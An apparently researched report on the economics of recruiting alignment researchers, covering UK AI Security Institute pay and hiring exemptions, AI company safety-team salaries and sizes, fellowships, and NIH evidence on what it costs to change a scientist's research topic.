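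The AI Security Institute's salaries compare better with pay at British public research bodies than with pay at companies. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. The AI Security Institute pays about as much at level 5 and has two higher levels. Pay is therefore a plausible reason for an academic to move there, since they may well get a raise, but an obstacle for a company researcher, who would take a large cut.

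### Hiring without open competition

Departments must normally fill civil service posts through fair and open competition. In January 2026 the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, explained in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* why it had let the institute depart from this rule. The institute had approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who were used to applying for a job and starting it in about a week.

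Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The department argued for an exemption on the grounds that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the rest of government did not have people with the necessary skills.

The Commission responded by piloting what it calls "class approvals". It set conditions on the type of role and the method of selection, and the institute could then appoint a small number of people who met them. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly to the Commission, which monitored how it used the approvals. After the pilot went well, the Commission raised the number it allowed, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

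The Commission also publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 or above. Most of the institute's researchers probably rank below that senior grade, so outsiders can't use the list to count how many joined by exception.

The institute's advertisements suggest that the exception now covers ordinary technical posts. In early 2026 the institute still told applicants that it recruited "on the basis of fair and open competition". It dropped that sentence from the advertisements that closed in June and September, although it continued to advertise the jobs publicly.

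Hiring probably still takes longer than a week. Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team could expect six stages, from a CV review to an interview with senior leaders. Recruits then need a criminal record check and basic security clearance. The institute also strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires two years of recent residence in Britain. It can sponsor visas and hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but a researcher arriving from California may not yet be eligible for work that requires the counter-terrorism check.

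The Commission says exceptions give departments access to highly specialised skills for a fixed period. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which also suggests a limited stay. A limited stay may suit someone on leave from a company better than someone who has to build a reputation in a new subject.

### What the institute offers besides pay

The AI Security Institute promises its researchers plenty of computing power and access to several of the most capable models before release. Its Model Transparency team can also study reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) from several companies. A researcher at one company would not normally see its competitors' traces. For someone who studies how models deceive their overseers, this access may make up for a much lower salary.

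Researchers can also publish, work with outside groups and pursue ideas "without product pressure". The biologists described earlier accepted lower pay for this kind of freedom. But the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, The New York Times noted, and its researchers are not told how the companies train their most capable models. The institute also has no regulatory power, so it can't require a company to change anything.

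The institute does have ministers' attention. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release its model Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and its results appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model. In November the prime minister asked the institute to publish *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies.

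In the earlier model, this kind of influence raises *v*, the pay a researcher would give up if she were certain of the danger, because she can see how her work might reduce it. It gives a researcher who is worried about AI risk a reason to accept £90,000, but does very little to attract someone who has no view on that risk. Access to models and computing could attract either of them.

### Who joined, and who left

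Geoffrey Irving, the institute's best-known recruit in alignment, had led a team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. He agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024. Yarin Gal, a professor, became a research director. Xander Davies, who attended Harvard, joined the institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco and now helps lead the team that tries to break the companies' safeguards.

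Irving had worked on alignment for years, so he changed employers but stayed in his field. The institute's misuse and Model Transparency teams also consider people from other parts of machine learning, accepting broader experience with large language models in place of a record in safety. Training through a programme such as MATS helps an applicant but is not required.

Even an alignment scientist may do little alignment research at a government institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving estimates that at first about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Later, about 20% was on alignment and the rest was broad advice to most of the institute's research teams. He had expected the move to take him away from technical safety research, but came to think he had underrated what could be done outside the companies.

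Several senior people have since left or stepped back:

- Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- Oliver Ilott gave up the post of director. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed. By the end of November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors.
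- Irving left in 2026 to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and said he would stay on as an adviser.
- Gal had also gone by late November 2026, when the institute's careers page described him as its former research director.
- Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, citing personal circumstances. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

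Neither Irving nor Leung gave pay as a reason for leaving, and both kept a role at the institute. But people leaving public posts seldom complain about salary, and senior departures are little evidence of whether junior researchers stay. Coefficient Giving is funding Irving's new organisation, Resolution. The money let an experienced alignment researcher move from government to a nonprofit, and that move added nobody to the field. Resolution may also compete with the institute for staff.

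Losing well-known scientists also makes the institute less attractive to other researchers. When it advertised jobs on its misuse team in early 2026, it told applicants that Irving and Gal advised the team. By September it was advertising jobs on the same team at the same salaries, but mentioned neither of them.

### Had hiring stopped by late November 2026?

On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings. Four were actual posts, including a researcher for its Alignment Red Team and a workstream lead in its alignment group. The other four were "expressions of interest", through which the institute collects names in case it hires later. In late November, its careers page showed no open technical roles, and its only vacancy was for a workplace technology engineer to look after the institute's own systems.

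The page was probably not faulty or neglected, since it listed one current vacancy and correctly described Irving as the former chief scientist, but it may have left out the expressions of interest. The institute also doesn't seem to have run out of money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for it on 24 October, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists the same sum in the autumn budget.

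The institute had most likely paused technical hiring between rounds. It advertises posts with fixed deadlines, such as 7 June and 30 September, and fills them in batches, so it sometimes has no openings. The change of leadership may have lengthened the gap, because new directors often want to settle their plans before recruiting. Nothing suggests that the institute had stopped hiring for good, and with £120 million to spend, it has good reason to resume.

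The pause coincided with an unusually strong public warning from Burnham, who told members of parliament on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. A researcher who heard him and decided to work for the institute would have found no technical post to apply for, so the number of recruits that month doesn't measure the warning's effect.

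### The Alignment Project

The institute can also fund researchers without hiring them. Its Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications in its first round. By February 2026 it had awarded £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project, or three years' pay at the institute's highest salary.

A professor who wins a grant avoids some of the difficulties of a government job. She needs no security clearance, does not have to move to London, and is not subject to the institute's pay ceiling.

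About one application in 13 succeeded. The low success rate seems to reflect a shortage of places, but, as with the AI Safety Fund, it does not show how many applicants were ready to switch to alignment research. Judging how far the project draws people into the field would require knowing how many of the teams had never worked on alignment.

### The United States and the European Union

The British institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British annual budget, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That would put the British budget at around $80 million. The New York Times gave a larger figure of £360 million for the British institute's government backing, but this presumably covers several years and so isn't comparable with one year of American funding. If the American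 institute paid everyone the British top salary of about $195,000, its whole budget would cover 51 people, with nothing left for computing or offices.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also been an unsettled place to work. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the government was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information.

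A researcher considering an offer from the centre would have to guess who will run it in a year and whether its work will still be about safety. She would also need higher pay if she expected to stay only briefly, and an agency with a small budget would struggle to offer it. But the centre has a part in the government's plans to test the most capable models before release, so the work could still attract someone who wants influence and can easily return to her old job.

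The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose models, so it can offer technical staff a part in decisions that bind those companies, whereas the British institute has to rely on their cooperation. But EU staff rules set the Commission's pay scales, which probably leaves its managers less room than the British institute has to raise an offer for a sought-after researcher. Enforcement work may also involve little alignment research. A specialist who cares most about holding companies to account might still prefer that work to a better-paid research post.

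## What do AI companies' safety teams offer, and from whom do they hire?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, pay alignment researchers far more than governments do. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement lists salaries from $350,000, about 1.8 times the top salary at the UK AI Security Institute, and new recruits also receive shares. But these companies pay as much or more for research that makes models more capable, so their salaries do more to draw people out of universities than into alignment.

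### How large the teams are

Google DeepMind has had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, since 2016. By its own count, the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in 20 months. A team member said that any size from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on how the team was defined, and that the growth rates were based on one arbitrary definition. On those figures, the team started 2023 with 16 to 26 people and added 14 to 24. The count excludes Google staff who work on the safety of current products or on hostile inputs.

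The team has since taken on more work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes two years of projects, including a new area called "deep alignment", which tries to improve the behaviour of Google's Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later systems. Shah and Farquhar give no headcount, but they report that the team did much of the work in 2024 on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, and that many teams across Google now share that work. The number of Google employees who do some safety work has therefore probably grown faster than the team.

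The best available comparison of safety team sizes at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from a competitor, Rohin Shah, who leads the DeepMind team. In a February 2025 hiring notice, he guessed that Anthropic's team was probably a good deal larger than his own. He thought OpenAI's team, which had changed size drastically, had been about as large as his before people started to leave. Shah was comparing how many papers each company published per person, a method he called a very dumb baseline, and a high guess for Anthropic made his own team look more productive. If he was roughly right, the three teams together had between 100 and 200 people at their 2024 sizes.

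These numbers are small partly because the companies hire few people at a time. In the same notice, Shah said that a shortage of people was by far his team's biggest bottleneck, and estimated that a given percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. Yet the team expected to hold only one public hiring round that year, and warned that the jobs would be competitive. It evidently had plenty of applicants, so it must have lacked either posts or strong enough applicants. Higher salaries might attract stronger applicants but would not create posts.

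Even a team of that size costs a lot. Shah was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, for years the largest foundation in the field, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on his team.

### Salaries, bonuses and shares

California requires employers to publish the salary range for a job, but not the value of any shares. Outsiders can therefore compare salaries between teams quite well, but total pay much less well.

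In January 2026, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for research on its Alignment Science team. By March the range was $350,000 to $500,000, a 47% increase at the top. Pay for other research rose too. In January, Anthropic offered $340,000 to $425,000 to people preparing the data on which it trains models, and it has since advertised that job at $350,000 to $500,000, the same range as for alignment research.

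Other Anthropic jobs can pay more than alignment research. In June, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* advertisement, for work on the first and largest stage of training a model, had a range of $350,000 to $850,000, while the company was still offering alignment researchers no more than $500,000. But its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement had the same $850,000 maximum, so Anthropic evidently does not pay less for everything related to safety. It may value interpretability scientists more highly than alignment researchers, or the alignment advertisement may cover fewer levels of seniority.

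Google DeepMind offers engineers about the same pay for safety work as for other work on its models. Its listing *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) gives a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 plus a target bonus of 15%, and the company offered the same for pretraining. The top of the range in *Research Engineer, Gemini Code Post-training, DeepMind*, a job improving the model's programming, is $1,000 lower. A senior scientist who trains Gemini to behave safely can earn up to $365,000 plus a target bonus of 25%, according to Google DeepMind.

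| Employer | Work | Advertised in 2026 | Salary | Target bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment | January | $315,000–$340,000 | |
| Anthropic | Alignment | June | $350,000–$500,000 | |
| Anthropic | Training data | January | $340,000–$425,000 | |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | May | $350,000–$850,000 | |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | June | $350,000–$850,000 | |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment | July | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% |
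| Google DeepMind | Pretraining | June | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Coding | August | $174,000–$252,000 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Safety training, senior | June | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% |

Shares can be worth more than the salary. A company typically promises a new employee shares and hands them over in instalments, often across four years, so anyone who leaves early loses the shares not yet received. Google's parent company, Alphabet, trades on a stock exchange, so its employees can usually sell their shares soon after receiving them. Shares in a private company are harder to value, and employees may have to wait until the company arranges a sale.

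If a company grows, its shares can raise a researcher's total pay far above the advertised salary. Anthropic shares worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth $22.5 million at a valuation of $900 billion, less the effect of new shares issued to later investors. Someone who joined in 2023 for a modest salary may therefore have become rich, though neither she nor Anthropic could have counted on it. A researcher who joins now gets a higher salary but cannot expect her shares to grow as much.

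Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that most researchers at the leading companies earn around $1 million a year in total pay. This is a rough figure based on pay data for mid-level OpenAI researchers from the website Levels.fyi, and it does not separate out alignment researchers. If Anthropic's alignment staff earn about the same, shares and bonuses make up at least half of their pay.

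Epoch AI estimates that a few researchers earn more than $30 million. It says this is because one person's idea can improve a product with almost a billion users, and because several good researchers can't replace an outstanding one. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten large experiments, and its best researcher would learn something from three of them while a very good one would learn something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help if they would all learn from the same two. Better training methods also bring in revenue quickly, while the value of better ways to detect deception is harder to price. The largest offers probably go mostly to people who make models more capable, though advertisements aren't enough to confirm this.

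Google does not promise recruits a set number of shares, and Google DeepMind warns that share grants are discretionary, need approval from Alphabet's board or its delegate, and create no right to further grants. Anthropic will match employees' donations of shares to some extent. This matching may be worth more than an equal raise to a researcher who wants to fund safety work as well as do it.

### The gap between universities and companies

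In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) measured how far university pay has fallen behind. They matched researchers' publications to confidential US Census Bureau data on the researchers' employers and earnings. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing after leaving a university. They counted someone as an AI researcher if she had published more papers in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field.

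The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university or college, so it includes hospitals and nonprofit alignment groups such as Redwood Research.

Between 2001 and 2021, top pay for AI researchers rose far more in industry than in universities. The pay needed to be in the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The industry figures include shares that employees had received and options they had exercised, but not options they still held or later gains in share value, so they probably understate the gap.

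Average pay for AI researchers in universities rose from $73,000 to $87,000, but fell 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues think the fall is largely because a larger share of the people they counted were doctoral students and part-time teachers by 2021. It doesn't mean that professors' salaries fell by a fifth.

To estimate what an individual gains by leaving a university, they compared researchers who moved from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. Comparing only people who changed jobs matters because those willing to move may be more ambitious or more unhappy than colleagues who stay. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry earned 63% more than those who had changed universities, after adjusting for the difference between the two groups before the move. For scientists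 in general, the gain was 23%.

The 63% is an average over many employers, and most of the data predates current salaries, so someone joining Anthropic today would probably gain more. It also covers only people who chose to leave. Professors who stayed may have had worse offers and so would have gained less by moving.

Even so, over nine in ten AI academics under 40 stayed in universities from one year to the next, during a period when top industry pay more than tripled. The share of AI researchers leaving universities each year rose from about 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, and among those under 40 it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry up to five years later.

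After moving to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and produced many more patents. If alignment researchers do the same, a count based on published papers, like Silva's, will miss some of the people companies hired and may treat a professor's move to a company's alignment team as a loss to the field. Companies' safety teams do publish, though, so their researchers may not follow this pattern.

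Some professors can join a company without leaving their university. Before ChatGPT, the leading companies often let established academics keep a part-time university post, Fortune (2025) reported. Professors disagreed about whether this had changed, but one at New York University thought competition for talent had made such arrangements rarer. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs became more common among AI academics after 2017, though their data stop in 2021 and miss most consulting work. Keeping a university post makes it less risky to try alignment, whether a professor works part-time at a company or has a grant. If companies now insist on full-time work, moving is harder for established researchers, who have the most to lose.

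Nonprofits' pay falls between that of universities and companies. Nonprofits have no shares to offer, so one that matched Anthropic's $350,000 salary would still offer much less in total. But foundation money allows some of them to pay that salary. Redwood Research's latest grant would pay 100 people $350,000 a year for two years if Redwood spent nothing on computing or offices. It will spend a great deal on both, but it could still afford high salaries for a smaller staff.

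### Who gains from moving

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who earns $180,000, is a professor. If she thought advanced AI posed no danger, she would want at least $220,000 to move. Anthropic's lowest alignment salary is $350,000, not counting shares, so she would accept the job regardless of her views on AI risk.

Google's offer is closer. The bottom of its range plus the full target bonus comes to about $200,000, which is what she would accept if she put the risk at 10%. If she put the risk at zero, her decision would depend on what the shares were worth. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000. Anthropic would pay seven times that in salary alone.

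A company that would hire a university researcher for alignment might well hire her for other research too. Her alignment salary should then be compared with her best other offer, which could be far more than her university salary. If a pretraining team offered her $500,000 and an alignment team offered $400,000, choosing alignment would cost her $100,000 a year. She might also find pretraining easier to start if her expertise is in optimisation. The higher pay in industry explains why she left the university, while her interests or her beliefs about AI explain why she chose alignment. Comparing only her old and new salaries would wrongly suggest that money explains both decisions.

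A researcher at an alignment nonprofit can easily move to a company's safety team, since she already knows the subject. If she earns $200,000, Anthropic would pay her at least 75% more, and she would also gain shares, computing power and access to models that outsiders can't study. She might still refuse, for example because she thinks the company is making AI more dangerous, or because she wants to publish whatever she finds. The higher salaries that Coefficient Giving advises budgeting for probably go partly towards keeping people like her where they are. Whether she moves or stays, foundations and companies are paying more for the same researchers, and the field grows only if the higher pay also attracts outsiders.

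A researcher on a pretraining team at Google DeepMind would not earn more by moving to alignment, because the salary range is the same. She would move only if her interest in alignment and its importance together outweighed the switching cost. With the earlier numbers, she would have to put the risk from advanced AI at 20% or more. If she earned $600,000 on Anthropic's pretraining team and took the top alignment salary of $500,000, she would have to put it at 70% or more.

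These thresholds may be too high. A researcher who transfers within a company gives up less than one who changes employers, since she keeps her colleagues, tools and shares. Someone earning $600,000 may also be willing to give up more for work that matters to her than someone earning $180,000. But a voluntary transfer at equal or lower pay is unusually good evidence that a researcher moved for reasons other than salary.

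### Paid fellowships as a way in

Fellowships let people try alignment research before a company commits to hiring them. Anthropic runs several groups of fellows a year. Each fellow receives $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and mentoring from an Anthropic researcher. Most use models that anyone can download or pay to use. Fellows aim to produce something public, such as a paper, and the company says over 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper. Anthropic expects fellows to work 40 hours a week for four months, with a possible extension.

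Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total stipend at a little more than $65,000. Anthropic also spends about $60,000 on computing for each fellow, nearly half of its combined spending on stipend and computing. The computing budget lets fellows run experiments they could not afford themselves, and publishing a paper helps them start to build a reputation in a new subject.

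The $65,000 stipend for four months as a fellow is more than a postdoctoral researcher on $50,000 earns in a year. A professor or engineer on $180,000 would give up $60,000 in salary to receive it, but would have to arrange leave or resign without knowing whether a job would follow. A company researcher on $350,000 would lose about $117,000, plus any shares due in that period. The programme is therefore most attractive to students, postdocs and junior engineers. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic was stressing its openness to people from varied backgrounds, unlike elite programmes that look mainly at academic credentials. Students who come through the programme are new to the profession, and a company that wanted experienced machine learning researchers to change subject would need to offer something closer to their current pay.

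MATS, the training programme that Coefficient Giving helped to start, has about 14 to 25 applicants for every place. Each year it admits as many people as the three companies' safety teams probably employed in 2024. Those teams can't have hired most of its alumni, so those who stayed in the field must have found jobs mostly at nonprofits, universities, governments and newer companies.

Google DeepMind has no fellowship quite like this in alignment, but its staff mentor outside researchers, some of them through MATS. According to Google DeepMind, around ten members of the team supervised about 50 outside researchers in the year before February 2025, who produced about 25 papers. Outside researchers get a mentor and a publication but no company salary. That may be enough for a student with university funding to change her thesis topic.

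More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic Fellows joined the company full time, and many of the others took safety jobs elsewhere. Anthropic uses the four-month program partly to evaluate potential hires. As with MATS, this is evidence that the fellowship leads to jobs, but not of how many fellows would otherwise have stayed out of alignment. It would help to know what fellows did beforehand, because someone who came from an alignment reading group needed less persuading than someone who had spent three years on computer vision.

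Counting Anthropic's fellows has become a poorer way to measure growth in alignment research. Built In reports that the company has extended its fellows programme to five tracks: AI safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and economics and policy. A fellow who works on faster training is learning to do Anthropic's research outside safety. Some people drawn by the programme's reputation for safety may end up in jobs doing that other research.

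### Newcomers and people who were already there

Experienced engineers from other parts of machine learning could apply for the companies' safety jobs. Anthropic asks alignment applicants for substantial experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research. Google DeepMind requires three years of software or machine learning work and treats safety experience as an advantage. In 2025 its safety team told applicants that they didn't need a doctorate or to have read hundreds of papers and posts on alignment.

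But Google DeepMind also wants applicants to share its concerns. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, want people who accept that AGI may come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. Applicants whose past jobs don't make this clear should explain why they want to "pivot". Farquhar and Shah ask them to give their real reasons bluntly, and promise that a person will read the explanation.

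This requirement makes it hard to separate the effects of pay and belief. A survey of the team would show that nearly everyone was worried about AI, but the team chose people partly for that reason, so the survey would not show how many had applied because of the salary. An applicant mainly interested in the job would also have good reason to exaggerate her concern, and interviewers may detect some of this, though probably not all. In the earlier model, Google DeepMind makes no offer to someone who puts the risk at zero, however low her reservation pay.

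Most of the named moves are between organisations that already did alignment research, so one team grows and another shrinks. Jan Leike, a mentor for Anthropic's Fellows, previously helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team. Geoffrey Irving has changed employers several times without leaving the field. A list like this will overrepresent well-known scientists, because people who are new to alignment have not yet had a chance to become known for it. Farquhar and Shah report that many of the outside researchers their team has mentored now work full time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

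A company's alignment team can grow by many more people than it adds to the field. In a hypothetical example, a company adds 20 people to its alignment team: six from nonprofits, four from competitors' safety teams, two from government, five straight from university or a fellowship, and three from its own product teams. The company reports growth of 20, but only the eight in the last two groups are new to alignment, and only the three from product teams are machine learning researchers who switched. None of the three companies' growth figures comes with such a breakdown.

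Hiring from nonprofits and government can still enlarge the field indirectly. If Redwood loses a researcher to Anthropic and replaces her with someone from computer vision, alignment has gained one person, even though Anthropic's recruit already worked in the field. This works when suitable people are waiting for a place in the field, since every departure opens one. But if skilled people are scarce, the nonprofit may look for months and then hire from another nonprofit, which will have the same problem.

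Some of the growth in companies' alignment research comes from reassigning existing staff. When Google spread its frontier safety work over many teams, some engineers presumably began testing for dangerous behaviour because their managers asked them to. An engineer who trains Gemini to follow its users' intentions is doing alignment work by most definitions, and she may have moved to it from improving Gemini's mathematical ability without a new contract, a raise or a change of opinion. Companies can expand alignment research faster this way than a foundation can by making grants, because the people already work there and know the models.

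Whether the researcher or the employer chose the work depends on the team. In 2025 members of Google DeepMind's safety team generally picked their own projects, if they could persuade Shah that the work might reduce the danger and find enough colleagues to join them. The frontier safety side assigned somewhat more of the work. An engineer who applied to Shah's team gave up something to join and had to explain why she wanted to, while one whose manager put her on safety testing for six months may return to her old work afterward.

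## How much money does it take to change what a scientist studies?

The $150,000 that the researcher in the earlier example loses by moving into alignment is invented, and no real measurement for machine learning researchers seems to exist. The closest measurements come from biomedicine. Economists used records of who applied for which grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, to estimate that even a modest change of subject costs millions of dollars. Other researchers have measured how many citations scientists lose when they change subject, and whether they accept lower pay to be allowed to publish.

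### Pricing a change of subject

Scientists who apply to the NIH usually propose their own topics. The agency also holds targeted competitions, in which its staff announce a fairly narrow subject, such as paediatric brain tumours or therapies for opioid abuse, and set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these competitions to estimate how much funding scientists want in exchange for changing direction.

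To measure how close each competition was to each scientist's earlier work, he borrowed the algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The algorithm gives each topic in a text a weight, which is higher if the text uses the topic often and if few other texts use it. It then multiplies each topic's weight in one text by its weight in the other and adds up the products. A competition on Zika vaccines therefore scores much higher against papers on Zika than against papers that share only a common word with it, such as "infection".

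Myers then looked at who applied. His data covered about 140,000 scientists and, counting every competition that each of them could have entered, some 20 million possible applications. Scientists made about one in 1,800 of them. He modelled the choice as

chance of applying = *a* + *σ* × similarity + *φ* × money + *δ* × expected rivals,

where "money" is the sum set aside for the competition, and *a*, *σ*, *φ* and *δ* are numbers he estimated from the data. Since *σ* measures how strongly a familiar topic attracts scientists and *φ* how strongly money does, *σ*/*φ* is the amount of money that makes up for losing one unit of similarity.

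Myers's model needs a term for rivals because a large sum also attracts other applicants. A scientist may pass up $10 million because she expects many rivals, and an analyst who ignored them would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about money. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money, added up the predictions for each competition to estimate how many rivals a scientist would expect, and reran the estimate with that number included. In one version of his results, leaving rivals out made the effect of money look about 40% smaller.

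Even after this correction, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies) in similarity increased the chance of applying about four times as much as the same relative rise in money. Most of this effect comes from the few scientists who are very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) describes the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity as roughly 100 times larger than that of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted competition therefore mostly draws people who already work on something very similar to its topic.

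In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Myers used the estimate to calculate that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

Part of the $4 million may compensate scientists for working on dull or unpromising topics, rather than for moving further from their earlier work. NIH staff told Myers that they often use competitions to fund areas where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding those areas for those reasons. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases and tends to favour those with better scientific prospects, which lowers the estimate. The regressions control for some features of the competitions, but a funder who chose a more exciting topic might pay less for the same change.

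### What the $4 million is

The expected award is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. In his online appendix, Myers defines the payoff from entering a competition as the expected award minus the cost of entering. A scientist with an even chance of winning a $2 million grant has an expected award of $1 million. At the same odds, the grant would have to be $8 million for her expected award to be $4 million.

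Myers's other figures are roughly consistent with this. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post, quotes the abstract of an early version of his paper, in which he estimated that changing what a scientist studies by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The appendix gives an average award of about $1.9 million over the life of a grant, and about half the applicants in one of his samples won. A typical applicant would therefore expect a little under $1 million, and four times that is nearly $4 million.

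The 30% can be checked in a similar way. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 1% more expected funding changes a scientist's direction by about 0.1%. A fourfold increase is 300% more funding, which gives 30% if the response stays proportional over such a wide range, though it may not. The NIH rarely offers anyone that much, so the $4 million is an extrapolation from how scientists responded to smaller differences.

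The similarity scores are likelihoods, and Myers warns against reading them as percentages, so a 30% change doesn't mean that a scientist spends 30% of her time on something new. He illustrates the scores with real papers, starting from a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, while an average one would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. A scientist would need about four times the expected funding to choose the average project over the very similar one. A move from computer vision to AI control looks much larger than the step between these two projects, since both are vaccine research in monkeys.

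The $4 million is also research funding, most of which a scientist can't take home. A professor who would give up at most $150,000 of her own income to avoid changing subject might refuse millions in grants if she values a dollar of research funding at only a few cents of pay. The $4 million therefore can't be used directly as the switching cost *C* in the earlier choice model. It indicates how scientists trade research money against familiar work, which is much closer to a professor's decision about a grant than to an engineer's decision about a job.

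### What winners did afterwards

An application shows only that a scientist is willing to change direction. To see whether winning a grant changed scientists' research, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but had different chances of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. At the NIH, panels organized by scientific area judge proposals, while separate institutes, each concerned with certain diseases, fund them from their own budgets. Two equally rated proposals can therefore have different outcomes because of how much money their institutes have and which other proposals those institutes are considering that year. Without this comparison, any difference between winners and losers might only show that winners were better scientists or already more interested in the topic.

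The sample included about 29,500 applications on topics the scientists chose themselves and 4,900 to targeted competitions. Winners of the targeted grants published more than applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, so the money did change what they studied. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers describes this finding differently in his 2024 slides, where he says that redirections are persistent. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a change that lasts four years is persistent compared with one that disappears after the first paper. His charts follow the scientists for five years after the decision, which is too short to show a permanent change of field.

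The scientists in Myers's data may have returned to their earlier topics at about the time their money ran out, since the average award would last nearly five years at its first-year rate of about $400,000. If alignment researchers behave the same way, a two-year grant would yield roughly two years of alignment research, plus the papers still being written when it ends. A funder who wants someone to stay would have to plan for renewals from the start. Myers suggests that a lasting change of focus may take much larger sums.

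In the published article, Myers finds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeting. In his fullest estimates, winning either kind of grant led scientists to publish in journals that were cited about 7% more often on average. Asking for a particular topic did not seem to lower the quality of the work.

Myers was surprised that almost no major funding agency pays explicitly for scientists to change topics. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist refocus her laboratory, because funders nearly always expect papers. The Princeton grant for two students to explore a move into alignment and the transition grants that Open Philanthropy offered to individuals are close to what he had in mind. They are small compared with the sum he estimated it takes to change a scientist's topic, but they pay for the months a newcomer spends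 reading and failing, which a normal project budget seldom does.

### The pivot penalty

Applicants may be right to want compensation, because papers outside a researcher's usual area do worse. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far each of 25.8 million papers had moved from its author's past work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author's earlier papers cited. A paper scores 0 if it cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites entirely different ones.

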